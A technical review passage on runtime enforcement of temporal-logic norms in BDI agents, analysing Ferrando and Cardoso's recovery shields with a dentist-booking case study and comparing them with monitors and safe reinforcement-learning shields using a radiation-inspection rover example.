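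Norms usually apply to several agents, which may have different programmers. Enforcement can either make a violation impossible, as a shield does, or punish it. For example, a city can close a road to keep cars out, or leave it open and fine the drivers who use it. With fines, an agent can still decide to break the rule if its goal is important enough.

A shield for a plan also requires access to the agent's source code, because someone has to annotate the plan. An organisation that enforces norms may not have this access, so it has to observe and restrict agents from outside. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues study this problem in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, using mechanisms they call guards. They point out that a norm that is enforceable in theory may not be enforceable in practice.

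## Suspending and resuming plans with recovery shields

The shields from 2023 treat a violation as a failure, so the agent undoes the plan's steps and tries another plan for the same goal. But some problems pass if the agent waits. For example, an appointment might clash with another one that could still be cancelled. In 2025, Ferrando and Cardoso changed the shields to suspend an intention and resume it later. This raises the question of whether later events can repair a violation at all.

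### Changes to the shield

A shield is now a tuple $\langle \sigma, \varphi, i \rangle$ of a trace, a formula and the intention beneath the shielded plan. It no longer lists the plans the agent has tried, because the agent keeps the same plan. When a shield detects a violation, the agent suspends the whole intention and continues with its other intentions. A new step in the reasoning cycle checks which suspended intentions can resume.

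The trace records when the agent adds or deletes beliefs and goals, but not its actions. Ferrando and Cardoso omit them because recovering from actions requires separate rules for each domain. Beliefs and goals are internal to the agent, so recovery is easier to automate. However, such a shield cannot forbid an action, so it could not stop the inspection rover from driving to a contaminated waypoint, even if the agent had a radiation map.

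In Ferrando and Cardoso's 2023 version, a shield observed only the events of its own intention. Now every event for which the agent selects a plan is added to the traces of all shields, including those of suspended intentions. The event can come from another plan or from another agent's message.

This changes the meaning of "next" in a formula. Suppose a plan adds the belief $b$ and then adopts the goal $g$, and the shield enforces

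$$G(+b \to X\,{+!g}).$$

A shield that observes only this plan finds no violation. But if a message from another agent arrives between the two steps, the next event after $+b$ is no longer $+!g$, and the new shield reports a violation even though the plan is executing correctly.

### Waiting before a violation

In the first example from Ferrando and Cardoso, a plan for the goal $t$ adds the belief $b$ and then adopts the goal $g$. The formula is $G(+b \to X\,{+c})$, and the belief $c$ comes from the environment or another agent. After $+!t, +b$, the step $+!g$ would complete a bad prefix, so the shield holds it back. If $+c$ arrives next, the plan can continue:

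$$+!t,\ +b,\ +c,\ +!g.$$

This trace satisfies the formula. Waiting works because the agent suspended the plan while the trace was still inconclusive, and the forbidden step never entered it. But if any other event arrives before $+c$, the trace becomes a bad prefix, and a shield that observes the whole agent is more likely to receive such an event.

The formal rules use the wrong test for this case. They suspend an intention if the shield's trace violates the formula and resume it once the trace no longer does. But as in the 2023 version, the trace without the blocked step never violated the formula. The prototype instead rechecks whether the blocked command is safe.

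### Generating a recovery condition

An event from outside the plan may already be in the trace when the agent detects the violation. Ferrando and Cardoso introduce recovery shields for this case. A recovery shield specifies a condition $\psi$, which the agent generates from the trace, for resuming the suspended intention, and does not restrict the agent.

Let $\sigma[k]$ be the $k$-th event. The generation function first finds the earliest violation,

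$$j = \min\{\,k : \sigma[1] \cdots \sigma[k] \not\models \varphi\,\},$$

and then requires that this event and every later one eventually be undone:

$$\psi = \mathit{gen}(\sigma[j]) \land \mathit{gen}(\sigma[j+1]) \land \cdots \land \mathit{gen}(\sigma[n]),$$

where $n$ is the length of the trace. The function $\mathit{gen}$ has four cases:

| Event | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|
| Belief added, $+b$ | $F(-b)$ |
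| Belief deleted, $-b$ | $F(+b)$ |
| Goal added, $+!g$ | $F(-!g)$ |
| Goal deleted, $-!g$ | $F(+!g)$ |

In the second example, the formula is $G(+b \to X\,{+!g})$ and other agents or the environment cause the events $+c$ and $-d$ directly after $+b$. The first violation is at $+c$, so the recovery condition is $F(-c) \land F(+d)$.

The recovery shield starts with an empty trace and records events during the suspension. When this trace satisfies $\psi$, the agent resumes the intention and appends the recorded events to the old traces of its safety shields, so that the shields can detect any new violation that occurred in the meantime.

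The function includes every event after the first violation because several may have contributed to the problem, but this also brings in unrelated events. For example, if a weather report arrives between the violation and the suspension, the plan cannot resume until the agent deletes the report. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that the condition for resuming may contain unnecessary requirements, and that a suitable condition may not exist.

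Goals cause a further difficulty because a suspended plan may wait indefinitely for the failure event $-!g$. If another intention adopts $g$ after the violation and achieves it, that event does not occur.

### Booking the dentist

The case study has three agents: a human, an assistant and a dentist. The human asks the assistant to book an appointment at 15:00. A slightly simplified version of the assistant's plan is:

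```
@shield[G(not +blocked(Time))]
+!book_dentist(Time) : not blocked(Time) <-
    .send(dentist, achieve, booking(Time));
    .wait({+dentist_confirmation});
    .print("Booking successful!").
```

The first step is to ask the dentist to make the booking, and the second is to wait for the confirmation. While the plan is running, the shield forbids adding the belief that the time is blocked. At run time, `Time` takes the value 15.

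One second after making the request, the human tells the assistant that 15:00 is no longer free, perhaps because a friend has suggested going to the cinema. The friend cancels, and five seconds after blocking the time the human frees it again. The intended run is as follows:

| Approximate time | Event | Three-valued verdict on $G\,\neg(+\mathit{blocked}(15))$ | Recovery condition $F(-\mathit{blocked}(15))$ |
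|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | `+!book_dentist(15)` | ? | None yet |
| 1 second | `+blocked(15)` | False | Created but not met |
| 6 seconds | `-blocked(15)` | False | Met, so the plan resumes |

The suspension has little effect on the booking. The assistant sends its request before the human blocks the time, and the dentist's program confirms every request after one second, so the dentist expects the patient even while the assistant's plan is suspended. If the friend had not cancelled, the plan would have stayed suspended, and nothing in the program would have cancelled the appointment. Ferrando and Cardoso left actions out of their shields because some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone.

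The formal rules alone do not produce this run. An event enters the traces only if the agent selects a plan for it, and the published program contains no plan that reacts to `+blocked(15)`. In addition, the rules suspend an intention only when one of its goals fails, and the booking plan has no subgoals. The prototype can suspend the plan because it inserts a checking goal before every command.

### Why undoing an event does not repair the trace

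Ferrando and Cardoso say the generation function is sound, meaning that if $\psi$ holds, the trace satisfies $\varphi$ again. They omit the formal proofs for lack of space. Under standard LTL, the claim is false for safety properties.

A bad prefix stays bad whatever follows, even if the later events satisfy $\psi$. In the dentist example, freeing the time does not remove `+blocked(15)` from the trace. In the second example, the trace after resumption is

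$$+!t,\ +b,\ +c,\ -d,\ -c,\ +d,\ +!g,$$

and the event directly after $+b$ is still $+c$.

The prototype uses *LamaConv*, a library from the University of Lübeck that can generate three-valued and four-valued monitors from LTL formulas. Once either kind of monitor reports a definite "false", its verdict can no longer change, and *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* calls such monitors useless from that point on.

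The resumed shield keeps the old trace, so it should reject every further goal in the plan. Suppose the booking plan had one more subgoal. The agent would resume, fail at this subgoal and suspend the plan again. The generation function would start from the same first violation, but the trace would now also contain the unblocking. The new condition would be

$$F(-\mathit{blocked}(15)) \land F(+\mathit{blocked}(15)).$$

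The new recovery shield starts with an empty trace, so the human would have to block and free the time again. The plan would then get stuck at the same subgoal.

The published plan avoids this under the formal rules because its remaining steps are actions, which the rules do not check. The prototype checks every command, yet Ferrando and Cardoso write that the booking goes through. The prototype presumably does not evaluate the old trace as the rules prescribe, but they do not explain what it does instead.

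### When the problem comes back

The recovery condition has another weakness, which remains even if the old violation no longer counts. Once the agent has deleted $b$, a formula of the form $F(-b)$ stays true even if the agent adds $b$ again. When $\psi$ has several parts, they can become true at different times.

Suppose a weather report arrived between the blocking of 15:00 and the suspension. The condition is then $F(-\mathit{blocked}(15)) \land F(-\mathit{report})$. The following events satisfy it:

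| Event during the suspension | Is 15:00 blocked? | Time freed at some point? | Report deleted at some point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-blocked(15)` | No | Yes | No |
| `+blocked(15)` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `-report` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent resumes the booking after the last event, even though the time is blocked. Appending these events to the safety shield's trace, which was meant to catch such cases, doesn't help because the trace already contains the original violation, so the verdict is "false" whether or not the time is blocked.

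### Resetting the monitor

One remedy is to start a new evaluation when the plan resumes. Cimatti and colleagues developed monitors with a reset signal for systems that keep running after someone has dealt with a fault. After a reset, the monitor evaluates the formula from a new position but keeps the information from earlier observations.

Their example is $G\,\neg p$, which has the same form as the dentist's formula, together with the assumption that $p$ occurs at most once. When $p$ occurs, the monitor reports a violation. After a reset it reports "true", because the assumption rules out another $p$. A monitor that restarted from scratch would lose its record of the first $p$ and return "?". If $p$ occurs a second time, the resettable monitor reports that the system has broken the assumption.

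With a reset, the dentist's shield would enforce the absence of new blocking events after resumption, but not the original formula for the whole run. A reset can also discard unfinished obligations. In the second example, $+b$ occurs before the reset, so the shield would no longer require the plan to pursue $g$.

Maggi, Montali and colleagues, in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, compare resetting with two alternatives. A monitor can ignore a constraint once it is permanently violated, or it can skip the event that caused the violation and return to its previous state. Applied to the second example, the strategies have different effects:

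| Strategy | Monitor's state after $+b, +c$ | What the shield requires next |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Permanently violated | Nothing, because it no longer enforces the formula |
| Reset | Initial state | Nothing, because it has forgotten $+b$ |
| Skip | State after $+b$ | The goal $g$ |

Skipping comes closest to what Ferrando and Cardoso seem to intend, since the shield ignores the interference and still expects $g$. Skipping would even let the plan continue without waiting for $-c$ and $+d$.

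The strategy also affects how many violations a monitor reports. In one of Maggi and colleagues' examples, an investor who receives money must invest it before receiving more. The investor receives money twice in a row, asks for a low-risk investment, receives money again and finally buys bonds. With the reset strategy, the monitor reports one violation, because resetting erases the record that the first payment is still uninvested. With the skip strategy, it reports two. Maggi and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best for every application.

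### Judging the current state

The dentist's formula concerns an event, but the booking depends on whether the time is blocked now. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues point out that a monitor which always evaluates a formula from the first position cannot recover after a violation. A monitor can instead evaluate the formula afresh at each position, as monitors for past-time LTL do.

Let $b$ stand for `+blocked(15)` and $u$ for `-blocked(15)`. The condition that the time is not blocked becomes

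$$\neg(\neg u\ \mathit{since}\ b).$$

The formula is true if the human has never blocked the time or has freed it since last blocking it. If the agent resumes the plan only while the formula is true, unrelated events such as the weather report do not affect that decision.

In the dentist example, the agent could get the same result by checking the plan's context again before resuming it. The context already requires the time to be free, but the rules restore the intention without rechecking the context.

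### Finite traces and compensation

A finite-trace semantics helps only with some formulas. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) distinguish temporary from permanent violations, which correspond to the RV-LTL verdicts "presumably false" and "false". Even on finite traces, a blocking event permanently violates $G\,\neg(+\mathit{blocked}(15))$.

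By contrast, $G(+\mathit{request} \to F\,{+\mathit{answer}})$ is temporarily violated after a request and satisfied again after the answer. But the generation function returns the wrong condition, $F(-\mathit{request})$, so the plan stays suspended after an answer and resumes if someone withdraws the request. It would be simpler to resume the plan when the original formula holds again, and this would work as long as the answer does not have to come from the suspended plan.

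De Giacomo and colleagues also describe compensation constraints, which take effect when another constraint becomes permanently violated. The monitor keeps the original violation on record and checks whether the system responds properly. In the dentist example, a compensation constraint could require the assistant to cancel or move the appointment once the human blocks the time.

A recovery condition makes more sense as part of such a response than as a repair. Let $\mathit{step}$ mean that the booking plan executes a step, and let $W$ be the "weak until" operator, which is like $U$ except that its second condition need not ever occur. The agent could then enforce

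$$G\bigl(b \to (\neg \mathit{step}\ W\ u)\bigr).$$

After each blocking event, the plan takes no step until the time is free again. The agent can guarantee this safety property because it controls when the plan takes a step. It cannot guarantee the original formula, because the human decides whether to block the time. In supervisory control, that decision would be an uncontrollable event.

### Evidence and limits

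The evidence is the dentist scenario and a prototype with the same basic design as the 2023 one. The scenario shows one suspension and one resumption, with timings fixed in advance. Ferrando and Cardoso report no overhead measurements, no tests with several simultaneous violations and no comparison with hand-written failure plans.

Ferrando and Cardoso state that the agent must be able to observe all events relevant to its shields. For example, if the human frees the time without telling the assistant, the booking stays suspended, and the rules set no time limit on the suspension. They suggest inferring missing events from the agent's beliefs, and refer to research on monitoring with incomplete information.

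They also leave shared shields to future work. A shield shared between agents could enforce properties of a whole group, but the agents would have to combine their traces and coordinate their recovery.

A similar problem arises even between the plans of one agent. In another example from Ferrando and Cardoso, a plan books a blood glucose test for 10:00, and its shield forbids booking breakfast because the patient has to fast. The agent checks a new goal only against the shields of the goal's own intention, so a different plan can still book breakfast. The test's shield then detects the new goal as a violation, and the agent suspends the test while the breakfast booking goes ahead.

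## How BDI shields compare with monitors and with shields for learners

Monitors and shields check a growing trace against a formula, but they differ in how far they look ahead and what they can do about a violation. The table compares a plain monitor with three kinds of shield: Bloem and colleagues' shields for reactive systems, Alshiekh and colleagues' absolute shields for learning agents, and Ferrando and Cardoso's 2023 shields for BDI plans.

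| | Monitor | Reactive-system shield | Learning shield | BDI shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Nothing directly; it only observes | A circuit's outputs | An agent's actions | One plan and its subplans |
| What the designer supplies | A formula | A formula over inputs and outputs | A formula and an environment model | A formula, opposite actions and alternative plans |
| Look-ahead | None beyond what the formula implies | Unlimited, for all possible inputs | Unlimited, for all responses the model allows | The next command |
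| Response to a violation | Reports it | Changes the output in the same step | Removes or replaces the action beforehand | Blocks the command, undoes the plan and tries another |
| What its designers proved | Verdicts are correct and as early as possible | Every resulting trace satisfies the formula | The same, if the model covers the environment | No theorem |
| Cost before the run | Up to doubly exponential in the formula | Exponential in the specification automaton | Linear in the size of the game | Generating a monitor and inserting checks |
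| Cost during the run | One table lookup per event | One circuit step | One table lookup per action | One check per command for each active shield |
| How long it stays active | Until the verdict is final | The whole run | During and after training | Until the plan ends |
| Rover's visits to a radioactive waypoint | One | No shield exists | None | One |

The last row comes from a small version of the inspection rover's mission.

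### The rover as a safety game

The rover has to get from `wp1` to `wp3` through either `wp2` or `wp4`. Suppose the environment can make `wp2` radioactive at any time, while the other waypoints stay clean. The rover can measure radiation only where it is.

The game's states are the four waypoints and an error state. In each round, the environment chooses the reading at the rover's current position, then the rover drives to a neighbouring waypoint or waits. A high reading leads to the error state whatever the rover does. The environment model allows high readings only at `wp2`.

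The backward algorithm for safety games gives

$$W_0 = \{wp_1, wp_2, wp_3, wp_4\}, \qquad W_1 = \{wp_1, wp_3, wp_4\}, \qquad W_2 = W_1.$$

The first round removes `wp2`, because no move is safe once the reading there is high. The other three waypoints stay, since the rover can wait safely at any of them. The second round removes no more waypoints, so the winning region is $\{wp_1, wp_3, wp_4\}$.

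A learning shield therefore blocks the drive to `wp2` while the rover is at `wp1`. The rover can reach `wp3` through `wp4` without exposure, but the shield prevents it from ever taking the short route, even when `wp2` is clean.

A monitor for $G\,\neg(+\mathit{rad}(\mathit{high}))$ reports "false" only after the rover has reached `wp2` and recorded the high reading. The rover then drives on to `wp3` unless an operator stops it.

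No reactive-system shield exists for "the reading is never high". The reading is an input, and without an environment model it could be high anywhere, so the first round would remove all four waypoints. An engineer could instead forbid the output that sends the rover to `wp2`, but would have to know already that `wp2` is the dangerous waypoint.

The BDI shield reacts only after the rover has reached `wp2`, and the detour through `wp4` makes the trip four stretches of road instead of two. The shield doesn't reduce the exposure, because a rover without a shield would also visit `wp2` once and then leave. Turning back helps only if a high reading at `wp2` is a sign of worse radiation further along the route.

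Suspending the plan could make the exposure worse. Ferrando and Cardoso's 2025 prototype holds back a forbidden command and checks it again later. If that command adds `rad(high)`, it never becomes acceptable, so the rover would stay at `wp2` until another intention moved it.

### What a BDI shield gains and loses without a model

If `wp4` becomes radioactive even though the environment model rules this out, the learning shield lets the rover drive there. The BDI shield would react to a high reading at any waypoint the plan visits, because its formula doesn't depend on assumptions about where radiation can occur.

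The BDI shield can also complete missions that an absolute shield must prevent. Suppose exactly one of `wp2` and `wp4` is radioactive, and the rover can't tell which. The algorithm removes both, so the absolute shield keeps the rover at `wp1` forever. With the BDI shield, the rover tries `wp2` and, if the reading is high, returns and goes through `wp4`. It reaches `wp3` after at most one visit to a radioactive waypoint. This is better if the rover's electronics can tolerate a short exposure.

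A game that tracks which waypoints are contaminated also grows exponentially with the number of waypoints, while the BDI shield's monitor for the radiation formula always has two states.

However, a BDI shield can act too late even when the agent has all the relevant information. Suppose the rover's map marks another waypoint, `wp5`, as contaminated, and the shield forbids driving there. The waypoint `wp2` lies on an icy slope above `wp5`, and a rover that reaches `wp2` slides down to `wp5`. The BDI shield permits the drive to `wp2` and can't stop the slide, because the rover slides without a command that the shield could block. A safety game that includes the slide removes `wp5` in the first round and `wp2` in the second, so the learning shield keeps the rover off the slope.

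A BDI shield also covers less of the agent's behaviour than a learning shield, which covers every action while it is switched on. The BDI shield disappears when its plan ends, so if the rover later drives home under a plan without an annotation, nothing checks the route.

The two kinds of shield could work together. A safety game could restrict the rover's moves, and a BDI shield could check its readings for dangers missing from the model.

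### Do learning shields work through penalties?

Ferrando and Cardoso took the idea of shields from research on reinforcement learning, citing Alshiekh and colleagues. They write that those shields enforce a property by penalising the reward for commands that violate it, and that "No failure handling mechanism is defined whatsoever", mainly because learning agents lack a symbolic representation.

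The description of the penalty is wrong. Pre-shields and post-shields keep a forbidden action from reaching the environment whatever reward the agent receives, and the penalty for proposing one is optional. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work in which a human teacher adjusts the reward signal. They explain that their shield doesn't need to adjust it because the shield corrects unsafe actions both during learning and afterwards.

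A post-shield attached to an agent that has finished learning still keeps the rover away from `wp2`, whereas a penalty has no effect because the policy no longer changes. While the agent is still learning to avoid `wp2`, a penalty without a shield lets the rover visit it.

The claim about failure handling is partly right. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have no way to undo a failed attempt, but an action that never happened doesn't need undoing. They do provide an alternative, but only to a single action.

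Other learning shields have more explicit fallbacks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) lets the shield choose the optimal action when no action meets the safety threshold. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns one policy that maximises reward and a complete backup policy that minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At step $t$, the shield calculates the risk of the proposed action, assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards. If the risk is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

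This resembles the Simplex architecture with a learned backup. The thresholds must satisfy

$$\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted probability of a violation over the whole run. For a mission of $T$ steps, the designer can set each threshold to $\epsilon/T$. If the rover's mission has four steps and the limit is 0.1, the risk of each action must be below 0.025. The shield would permit the drive to `wp2` if the chance of radiation there was 2%, but not if it was 5%. The second case shows how cautious equal thresholds can be, since a rover that passed `wp2` once would still have stayed within the limit of 10%.

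RECREG's guarantee also depends on prior knowledge. If the transition probabilities are known, Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee safety from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate them from data, the guarantee is statistical. In a third version, the agent learns the risks without a model, and the theory guarantees only that the method converges.

An agent that starts with less knowledge has to learn the rest from experience, and its shield changes as it learns. In the experiments of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first model update came after 1,000 episodes and usually produced a very different shield, so the agent in effect had to learn in a new environment.

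### Another route to the same goal

Replacing an action still differs from replacing a plan. Suppose a trained rover always proposes driving from `wp1` to `wp2`, and a post-shield replaces this with a fixed safe action. Waiting and driving to `wp4` are both safe, and the correctness proof holds for either. If the fixed action is waiting, the rover proposes `wp2` again at the next step and never reaches `wp3`. Ranking `wp4` second would solve this, and so would further learning if the rover tried `wp4` often enough.

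The BDI agent starts with a second plan for the same goal, which contains the whole route through `wp4`. Waiting is not an alternative because it isn't a plan for inspecting the plant. The symbolic representation that Ferrando and Cardoso mention also lets the agent identify which earlier steps belong to the failed plan and try to undo them.

This advantage comes mainly from BDI programming rather than from the shield. According to *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions*, almost all BDI languages and platforms can handle failures, usually by choosing another plan for the failed subgoal. The shield adds the ability to turn a violation into a failure, undo the plan's effects and record which plans the agent has tried. The same paper proposes a different kind of recovery, in which an action from one intention helps another. For example, if a locked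 door blocks one of the rover's intentions and another intention includes unlocking that door, the first could continue once the door is unlocked.

A plan library also has gaps. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* explains that fixed libraries make an agent's reasoning fast but limit its flexibility. If both `wp2` and `wp4` were impassable, the rover would have no plan left, even if there was a third road. An automated planner could build a new plan from a description of the rover's actions. A learned policy proposes an action in every state, but whether that action is useful in an unfamiliar situation depends on what the agent has learned.

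### Predicting failures in BDI plans

BDI agents could look ahead along their own plans, but many BDI systems check only the current step, as Barkan and Kaminka (2019) point out in *Towards Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*. Their longer paper, *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*, gives the example of a Mars rover that visits three sites and needs its drill only at the last. If the drill breaks on the way to the first site, most BDI systems detect the problem only at the third.

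Their method works on a "recipe", a graph of behaviours that includes all the choices the robot might make. Some edges determine which behaviour comes next, and others break a behaviour down into smaller ones that run at the same time. Each behaviour has three lists:

- preconditions, which are beliefs that must hold before it can start;
- termination conditions, which are beliefs that signal its end;
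- "support keys", which name the beliefs it might change.

The algorithm starts from the robot's current beliefs and simulates every possible execution. The support keys don't specify how a belief will change, so the algorithm sets the belief's value to "unknown" once the behaviour has run. When a behaviour ends, the algorithm considers the different ways it could have ended and every behaviour that could follow. Finally, it removes every edge that isn't on a successful path. In the drill example, this would remove the drilling step as soon as the drill broke.

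The number of possible executions grows quickly. Even for $n$ behaviours in a single line, each with $t$ termination conditions, Barkan and Kaminka derive a bound of

$$t^{\,n-1}$$

search paths. For ten behaviours, this is 19,683 paths with three conditions each and about 387 million with nine. Their algorithm as printed branches on every combination of conditions, not just on each single one. There can be $2^t$ combinations, so the true worst case is higher. With three conditions, it would be about $8^9$, or 134 million paths. Branches, loops and nested behaviours increase the number further, and Barkan and Kaminka call the general problem super-exponential.

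Many of these paths reach the same behaviour with the same beliefs, and everything after that point is identical. The most effective of the three shortcuts merges them. With ten beliefs that can each be true, false or unknown, there are at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sets of beliefs for each behaviour. After merging, the number of beliefs matters more than the length of the recipe.

Barkan and Kaminka tested the shortcuts on random recipes with ten such beliefs. They made 675 runs for each combination of shortcuts, limited to an hour each, and used about 4,000 hours of processor time. Without shortcuts, runs on even small recipes didn't finish within three hours. With merging, every run finished for recipes with 40 behaviours and one termination condition each, but very few did for recipes with 3,906 behaviours. The number of alternatives at each level affected the running time more than the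 number of levels.

Published BDI recipes have between a few dozen and well over a hundred behaviours, so the method might work for some real agents. It is too slow to run before every command on a large recipe, but an agent could search only when an important belief changes, such as when the drill breaks. Barkan and Kaminka leave open when to run the search, but they mention earlier work by de Silva and Padgham in which programmers mark the points where a BDI agent should call a planner. Shield annotations could serve as such marks.

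Looking ahead along plans can be worthwhile. Barkan and Kaminka cite a navigation system by Belker and colleagues that predicted the outcomes of a robot's actions and chose better actions where possible, which improved performance by 42%.

Prediction would help the inspection rover if the agent already had a radiation map. Suppose the map marks `wp3` as contaminated and a BDI shield forbids driving there. Without prediction, the rover drives to `wp2`, finds the next command blocked, returns, and does the same through `wp4`. A search before departure would show that both plans must fail, so the rover could avoid all four drives. The search would have to check the shield's formula as well as the preconditions, which with a two-state monitor would at most double the number of situations to distinguish.

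Without a map, prediction doesn't prevent the exposure. The rover only gets the radiation reading for `wp2` by driving there, so the algorithm treats it as unknown. Barkan and Kaminka consider an optimistic version, which assumes that an unknown value satisfies every condition, and a pessimistic version, which assumes that it satisfies none. The optimistic version never removes a route that could succeed, but it would let the rover drive to `wp2`. The pessimistic version would rule out `wp2`, but also `wp4` and `wp3`, where the readings are unknown too. In their tests, the pessimistic version almost always predicted within a few iterations that the whole plan would fail, so they used the optimistic one.

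A safety guarantee requires the pessimistic version, because an unknown reading might be high. To make that version useful, someone would have to add the fact that `wp3` and `wp4` always stay clean. The learning shield takes the same assumption from its environment model.
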